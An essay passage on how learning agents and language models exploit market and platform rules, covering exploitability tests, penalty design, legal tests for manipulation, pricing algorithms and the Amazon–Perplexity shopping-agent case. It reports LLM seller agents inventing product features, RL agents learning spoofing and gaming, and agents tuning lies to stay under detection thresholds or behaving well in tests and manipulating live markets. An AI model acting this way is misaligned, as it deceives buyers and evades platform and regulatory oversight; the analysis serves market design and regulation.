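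If such a search finds nothing, it proves that no exploit exists, but only for one voter facing known ballots. Ten candidates allow more than 3.6 million rankings, and an agent in a market can also vary its prices, quantities, timing and number of accounts.

For larger markets, Xu, Jing and Pan (2026) use a measure called exploitability in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*. They train several electricity sellers together, then freeze all but one and train that one again to see how much more it can earn. In their simulation, the largest gain was 1.266 per cent and the average was about 0.2 per cent.

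A low figure on this measure means that no seller has found a much better response to the others. This could happen because all of them are already exploiting the rule, so despite its name, the measure does not show whether a rule has exploits. It is useful for checking that a simulation has settled before anyone draws conclusions from it. Xu and colleagues say that most studies of electricity markets skip this check and rely on profits levelling off during training.

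### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds no exploit, the rule may be safe, or the simulator may lack the action that would have worked. For example, an agent that can't log off in the simulator will never discover that logging off raises fares, however long it trains.

The platform's agent may also be too weak to find an exploit that exists. In the 2021 grid simulation, one learning algorithm more than quadrupled its income, but a second found no profitable strategy on the same grid. If the researchers had tried only the second, they might have concluded that the market could not be exploited.

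In *Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with an agent that bid in several linked electricity markets. With two markets, the agent discovered increase-decrease gaming and earned 99.8 per cent of the profit that an established method had calculated. With four, it earned much less unless the researchers introduced the markets in stages.

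Zobernig and colleagues then let the grid operator use the same reserved capacity for two purposes. The agent's profit fell slightly, although higher profits were theoretically possible. A regulator could easily take the drop as a sign that the new design resists gaming. The researchers suggest real bidders might also struggle to spot the remaining opportunities, but a better agent might find them.

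One way to judge a search is to run it on rules with known exploits. When Liu and colleagues did this, their search missed almost 39 per cent of the loopholes that people had found and regulators had closed. About 13 per cent of its distinct strategies matched no known amendment to the rules. Some of these may be new exploits and others may not work, so Liu and colleagues recommend that experts check every finding before anyone acts on it.

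### Caps, delays, deposits and penalties

Since testing will miss some exploits, a platform also needs to make the undiscovered ones less profitable. Suppose an exploit gains G and the platform detects it with probability d. If it does, it takes back the gain and charges a penalty F. The exploiter's average result is

(1 − d)G − dF,

which is zero or less when F is at least G(1 − d)/d. The table applies this to a $50 discount.

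| Chance of detection | Penalty as a multiple of the gain | Penalty for a $50 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | $50 |
| 20% | 4 | $200 |
| 5% | 19 | $950 |
| 1% | 99 | $4,950 |

JPMorgan's penalty was 2.3 times the profits it returned. If those profits were its whole gain, a penalty of that size would deter a trader who expected at least a 30 per cent chance of being caught.

The formula assumes that the exploiter knows d and bases its decisions on the average result. A program that learns only from experience may do neither. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 attempts in a row will go unpunished, after which the program may treat the exploit as safe. If the platform never detects an exploit, a penalty of any size will fail to deter its use.

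Disposable accounts cause a different problem, because a platform can't take more from an account than the account holds. If opening an account is free and the only punishment is closure, an exploiter with a 5 per cent chance of being caught still makes $47.50 per account on average. A $950 fine doesn't change that average if it isn't paid.

A refundable deposit of $950 per account would restore the deterrent. The shop wouldn't need to know who owned each account, because every false identity would need its own deposit. But few honest customers would put down $950 to save $50, and some don't have the money. If the shop wrongly penalised 1 per cent of honest customers, the average loss across all honest customers would be $9.50. A month's interest on the deposit, at 5 per cent a year, would add about $4. Together, these costs would use up more than a quarter of the discount.

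The shop can reduce the deposit by making detection more likely or the exploit less valuable. If it waited a month before paying the $50, it could check for cancellations and returns. If this raised the chance of detection to 50 per cent, a $50 deposit would be enough. Capping the discount at $10 as well would lower the deposit to $10. Honest customers would then wait longer and save less, but most would probably prefer that to risking $950.

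A delay also gives staff time to step in. At Mango Markets, a day's wait on large withdrawals might have kept the money in the exchange until the token's price collapsed. Delays slow an agent's search as well, because it has to wait to learn whether a trick worked, although it can run many accounts in parallel. Caps reduce the income from gaming but do not remove the incentive, as van der Holst and colleagues point out about price caps in electricity.

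### Penalties based on complaints

A good rating works like a deposit because a seller who loses it also loses future sales. But a platform often can't tell whether a seller lied and has only buyers' complaints as evidence. Some misled buyers never complain, and some complaints are mistaken. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty for this situation and tests it on language models that write product listings.

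Each seller has a rating r between 0 and 1, which recovers a little every round. The platform then subtracts

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of buyers who complain and τ is the share the platform tolerates. The number c sets the overall severity, and λ makes the penalty harsher for sellers with high ratings. Buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each lie by such a seller produces fewer complaints. Yang and colleagues set τ at about 7.5 per cent and λ at about 3.6. A seller with complaints from 5 per cent of buyers loses nothing, and a top-rated seller loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with a rating of zero.

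The tests used four older models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, in simulated markets with 30 sellers. Even when told to be honest, models under competitive pressure had invented 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added to listings. The new penalty did better than five other policies on a combined measure of misled buyers and honest sellers' losses. Under the new penalty, honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 91 per cent under a flat penalty and 89 per cent under the new penalty without its tolerated share.

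To set τ, the platform looks at the sellers with the fewest complaints and assumes they are honest. Yang and colleagues say this works if nearly honest sellers are the largest group. That condition may not hold in a market full of agents that invent most of what they add.

The penalty protected buyers by taking sales away from sellers that lied, but by itself it hardly changed what the models wrote. To see what would change it, the researchers also sent some sellers a note after their rating fell, instructing them to watch their rating and sales and reconsider whatever might have lowered them. The note didn't mention honesty. Other sellers received a generic note at the same times.

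| Condition | Effect on invented features |
|---|---|
| No penalty, generic note | Almost none |
| Penalty, generic note | Almost none |
| Penalty, note about rating and sales | 17 to 62 percentage points fewer, depending on the model |

The reduction lasted only if the note stayed in the seller's memory. Otherwise, sellers went back to lying once their ratings recovered.

A rational seller would weigh the extra sales from a lie against the sales it would lose later, so a large enough penalty would deter it from lying. The language models were not retrained between rounds, so a lost sale could affect their behaviour only if they worked out what had caused it. When they were told in every round how lies, ratings and sales were linked, the models often wrote about correcting themselves, but about half of the features they added were still invented. With the note, the share was between 6 and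 31 per cent.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest. The evidence is incomplete, because no group received the real note at the same times but without a penalty. A version of the note that appeared in every round made sellers honest even when lying carried no penalty, so the note's wording may explain much of their honesty.

The note also has to reach the seller's agent. A platform that supplies the agents can add it, but a seller that runs its own agent can leave it out, and a seller that profits from lying has a strong reason to. An agent trained by RL on its own sales wouldn't need the note, because the penalty would lower its reward directly. But it could also learn to lie rarely enough to keep complaints below the tolerated share. If 60 per cent of misled buyers complain, and 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, a seller could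 mislead about 4.5 per cent of its buyers without any penalty. If only 20 per cent of misled buyers complain, it could mislead about 17 per cent.

When Yang and colleagues told the models to exploit the tolerated share, they lied far too much and their ratings collapsed. A better-trained agent would probably come closer to the limit. Each simulated seller also kept the same account throughout, but a real seller with a ruined rating might open a new account.

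## Can a general ban on manipulation cover what specific rules miss?

Because testing misses some exploits, lawmakers and platforms often add a general ban to their specific rules. A specific rule fixes in advance what people may do, while a standard, such as a ban on manipulating the market, lets a judge, regulator or platform employee decide afterwards whether someone's conduct was acceptable. Take the shop that forbade customers to cancel an order within 24 hours of receiving a bonus. An agent that waits 25 hours before cancelling complies with that rule, but it would probably breach a ban on "abusing the bonus".

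A general standard is also harder to search for gaps than a specific rule. If a rule limits how quickly orders can be cancelled, an agent can cancel orders at different times and soon find the limit. But it might have to wait years to find out whether a court considers something manipulation. Prosecutors were still pursuing Eisenberg more than three years after his trades on Mango Markets.

A language model could read past decisions and predict what a court would condemn. An operator could use those predictions to stay well within the law or to find conduct that is only just legal, but they may not be reliable enough for either purpose. The model that Liu and colleagues trained failed to recognise most of its own exploits, although it was much weaker than today's leading models.

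The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply. Rules therefore suit frequent conduct, and standards suit rare, varied conduct. A new exploit is rare when one adaptive agent first finds it, but may be common a week later if other agents copy it. A platform could apply a general ban on manipulation, which is a standard, to the first cases and then write a specific rule for the rest.

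### The price of uncertainty

People who want to comply with a standard can't be sure what it forbids. Suppose an honest trade is worth $50 and an exploit is worth $200. A judge condemns the exploit 60 per cent of the time and mistakenly condemns the honest trade 10 per cent of the time. Anyone condemned keeps the gain but pays a penalty. A penalty above $333 makes the exploit unprofitable on average, and one below $500 leaves the honest trade worthwhile, so a penalty of $400 would work. If the judge condemned honest trades 20 per cent of the time, any penalty above $250 would make them unprofitable on average, so no penalty could deter the exploit without also deterring honest traders.

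Judges disagree about such cases. The Norwegian Supreme Court cleared the two Timber Hill traders by a single vote. A standard also leaves more room for selective enforcement. A regulator with limited staff has to choose its cases, and it may pursue the most profitable or least popular traders. A platform can overlook abuse by a large customer and close a small customer's account for the same thing.

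A different objection is that whoever writes a bad rule should bear its cost. The rule's writer can usually fix it more cheaply than anyone else, and will do so sooner if it bears the losses. Everyone else can then rely on what the rule permits. This argument is good in Timber Hill's case, because the firm lost its own money and could change its own program. It is much weaker when other people pay. California's grid operator wrote the formula that JPMorgan exploited, but electricity customers bore the cost. The money that left Mango Markets belonged largely to its users.

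### One agent under three legal tests

How the law defines manipulation matters a great deal when nobody told the agent to manipulate. The table shows how three legal tests apply to Byrd's simulated agent, which learned to spoof with profit as its only reward.

| Legal test | What the authorities have to show | How it applies to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing | The trader intended to cancel the order before anyone accepted it | Hard to prove until someone at the firm knows what the agent is doing |
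| FERC's anti-manipulation rule (for energy markets) | A fraudulent scheme or practice, whether intentional or reckless | Easier to prove, because running the agent without checking its trades might be reckless |
| EU market abuse regulation | The orders gave, or were likely to give, a misleading signal | Covers the agent, unless the firm shows a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice |

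The US futures regulator said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough to prove spoofing. A firm that trains an agent for profit and never checks the agent's orders may therefore be safer from a spoofing charge than one that checks them and lets the agent continue. The EU test covers misleading orders whether or not the trader meant to cancel them, although EU law requires criminal penalties only for intentional manipulation.

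Intent is easier to establish when people design the strategy. According to FERC, an internal JPMorgan presentation in January 2011 described "a new asset optimization strategy" that captured the make-whole payments. When the grid operator's market monitor asked JPMorgan's staff to explain the bids, they talked about getting the plants selected and responding to the real-time market but did not mention the payments. An RL agent doesn't produce a document like that presentation. A language-model agent may leave a written record of its reasoning, but that record can be incomplete or misleading, and the firm may not keep it.

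Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argued in 2021 that self-learning trading programs could undermine market abuse laws that depend on proving intent and causation. The law doesn't recognise an agent as a person, so someone else must have had the intent. The firm that runs the agent may have wanted only profit, and the company that built it may never have seen the trades. If each knows only part of what happened, a test that requires one person to have intended the whole scheme may not cover either of them.

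An effect-based test avoids this problem but can catch innocent conduct. A trader who places a large order and cancels it because of bad news may also have misled the market. She can explain why she cancelled, but a firm whose agent did the same may be unable to. The firm would then struggle to use the exception for legitimate reasons, even if its agent had reacted to the same news.

Lawmakers can also regulate how firms supervise their agents. EU law requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs and maintain controls against market abuse. A regulator then has to show inadequate controls rather than intent to manipulate. This gives firms a reason to look at what their agents do. But an agent could pass careful tests in a simulator and still manipulate the real market after its release.

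Regulators have started to issue guidance on autonomous agents. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warned in its annual oversight report in December 2025 that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets. The report created no new legal requirements. In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary framework under which people remain accountable for what their AI agents do. Neither document settles whose intent counts when an agent learns to manipulate on its own.

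### Is it fraud to mislead a program?

Many exploits work by getting a program to make a payment, so courts have to decide whether sending a program accurate but misleading inputs is wrongful. The Norwegian Supreme Court applied a law, similar to the EU's, that banned trades that gave misleading signals or set an artificial price, except for legitimate trades that followed accepted practice. Two facts weighed in the traders' favour. Their open trading makes it harder to argue that they misled anyone, and the experts' evidence supports applying the exception.

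The acquittal is final, but Norway has applied the EU regulation itself since 2021. A future court could give more weight to the artificial price and less to the fact that only a badly designed program reacted to the trades. Even so, the two definitions are close enough for the reasoning in the Norwegian case to be relevant.

The judge in the Eisenberg case, Arun Subramanian, focused on what Eisenberg had told the platform, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Wire fraud required a false statement, and the judge reasoned that Eisenberg had not misstated the value of his collateral because the software had measured it automatically. The prosecution argued that pressing a button marked "borrow" implied a promise to repay. The judge found no evidence that Mango Markets, which had no terms of service, required such a promise. He also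 noted that the button could just as well have been labelled "access collateral".

Under this reasoning, conduct that software permits can still be unlawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge did not consider the platform's design relevant to Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges. He assessed those trades by their effect on the broader market, and he threw out the manipulation convictions because the case was brought in the wrong district, not because he found the trades acceptable.

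Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal. In a filing on 22 December 2025, they argued that "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment and that the Mango Markets user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also compared the exchange's software to the programs that banks use to approve loans, and noted that people could change or pause it. The comparison is strong because someone who lies to a bank's loan program commits fraud even if no employee reads the application. But it doesn't rebut the judge's main point that Eisenberg had not told the software anything false.

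FERC's staff took a broader view of deception when they called JPMorgan's permitted bids fraudulent for misleading the market software. They relied on a power that Congress gave FERC in 2005 to combat gaming of energy markets. FERC's rule covers practices that operate as a fraud as well as false statements, so the two approaches are not strictly contradictory. JPMorgan settled, so no court decided whether a permitted bid can deceive a program. It is therefore also unclear whether the rule would cover an agent that exploits a payment formula without saying anything false.

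### Programs that raise prices by copying

Some harmful conduct escapes the law because it involves neither deception nor an agreement. Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs each of them $6. At $10, 100 customers buy it, and at $14, 80 do. Customers split evenly between the shops when prices are equal. The first shop uses a program that copies the second shop's price.

| | Each shop's sales | Each shop's profit |
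|---|---|---|
| Both charge $10 | 50 | $200 |
| The second shop raises its price to $14, and the program copies it | 40 | $320 |

Without the program, the second shop would lose its customers if it charged $14. The program means that the shop neither loses customers to its rival by raising its price nor wins any by cutting it, so it chooses the price that is most profitable for both shops. The shops never have to communicate, and the program's owner may not know why profits rose.

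Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms*, calls such programs gullible because they respond only to a rival's price. They are far simpler than the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues, and online retailers can set one up in a few clicks. The seller typically chooses which competitor to copy, how far above or below that competitor's price to go, and a minimum and maximum price. Schwartz cites research by Wang and colleagues finding that prices can rise further when a sophisticated program competes with a simple one than when two sophisticated programs compete.

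Two sellers of a book about flies showed how little these programs may understand. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 per cent, until the book cost $24 million. A $50 book would reach that price in about 55 rounds. A maximum price would have stopped the rise, but it would not stop a program from matching a rival's increase from $10 to $14.

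The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Amazon of deliberately exploiting programs that follow competitors' prices. According to its complaint, an Amazon tool called Project Nessie predicted when other shops would follow a price increase, raised Amazon's prices when they were likely to, and kept those prices high if the shops followed. The FTC alleges that this brought in more than $1 billion in extra profit. It based the claim on a general ban on unfair methods of competition, because the main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, does not prohibit firms from following each other's prices without an agreement. In September 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the case, but did not rule on whether the allegations are true.

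Even this broad standard may not help if nobody set out to raise prices. Schwartz points out that two sufficiently gullible programs could keep prices high without any firm intending it. He proposes a duty of care that would require users of pricing programs to make sure the programs are not unreasonably gullible. Liability would then depend on what a careful shop would have done rather than on what anyone intended or agreed.

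The proposal holds the owner of the exploitable rule responsible, much like the argument that Timber Hill should have borne its own losses. But Timber Hill already had a reason to fix its program, whereas a shop that profits from copying a higher price has none. Its customers bear the losses, so the case for legal pressure is stronger. It is hard to decide how exploitable a program can reasonably be. Copying prices also passes on a rival's discounts, and a small shop may be unable to tell whether its program raises or lowers prices overall.

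### Who answers for a shopping agent?

Platforms also write their own standards. A typical abuse clause allows a shop to withhold a reward or close an account if it believes a customer has misused an offer. The shop can apply the clause within minutes and doesn't have to prove intent to a court. However, the shop is deciding a dispute in which it has a stake, and some countries' consumer laws limit how far it can rely on vague terms.

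Amazon has tried to keep an agent from the AI company Perplexity off its platform altogether. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and to identify its agents, as Amazon's terms require. Amazon sued in November under federal and Californian laws against computer intrusion. In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction against the assistant, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court soon put the injunction on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

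On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the intrusion law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The outcome depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains the court's technical account:

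1. The user asks the assistant to find an item.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the court also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant.

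The ruling is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that it was a preliminary judgment on one set of facts. The result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. The court also left open contract and tort claims (torts are civil wrongs other than breach of contract). It did not consider whether a particular purchase, coupon or return was abusive, because the dispute was about whether the assistant could access the shop at all.

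If the user is the one who acts, the user may also be liable. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets, so supplying a tool does not always protect its maker.

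Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, on the evening of 20 September and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. Muse users saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords.

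Contract law helps platforms because they usually don't have to prove intent to show a breach. A customer who accepts a ban on abusing promotions may breach it through her agent even if she only asked for the lowest price. This can be harsh on the customer, who may not know how the agent got the discount. A shop could reasonably respond by cancelling the discount and reserve stronger measures for customers who continue after a warning.

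### A standard in the agent's instructions

A platform or employer can also give a standard to the agent itself. Anthropic did this in the airline test when it added a sentence to the policy explaining the purpose of the ban on changes. Like a legal standard, the sentence covered routes that nobody had listed, but the model applied it before acting. That avoids the years of delay before a court decides. It also avoids the question of whose intent counts, since the aim is to prevent the conduct rather than assign blame afterwards.

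Stating a rule's purpose works only if the agent's operator wants it to comply. An airline writes the instructions for its own customer service agent, but not for an agent that a traveller sends to its website. The traveller's agent may read the purpose in the airline's published terms and still have instructions to find the cheapest way to change the flight. It could use the stated purpose to predict which bookings the airline would investigate, and choose ones that look ordinary. The airline would then need software that checks each booking and staff who can refuse a refund.
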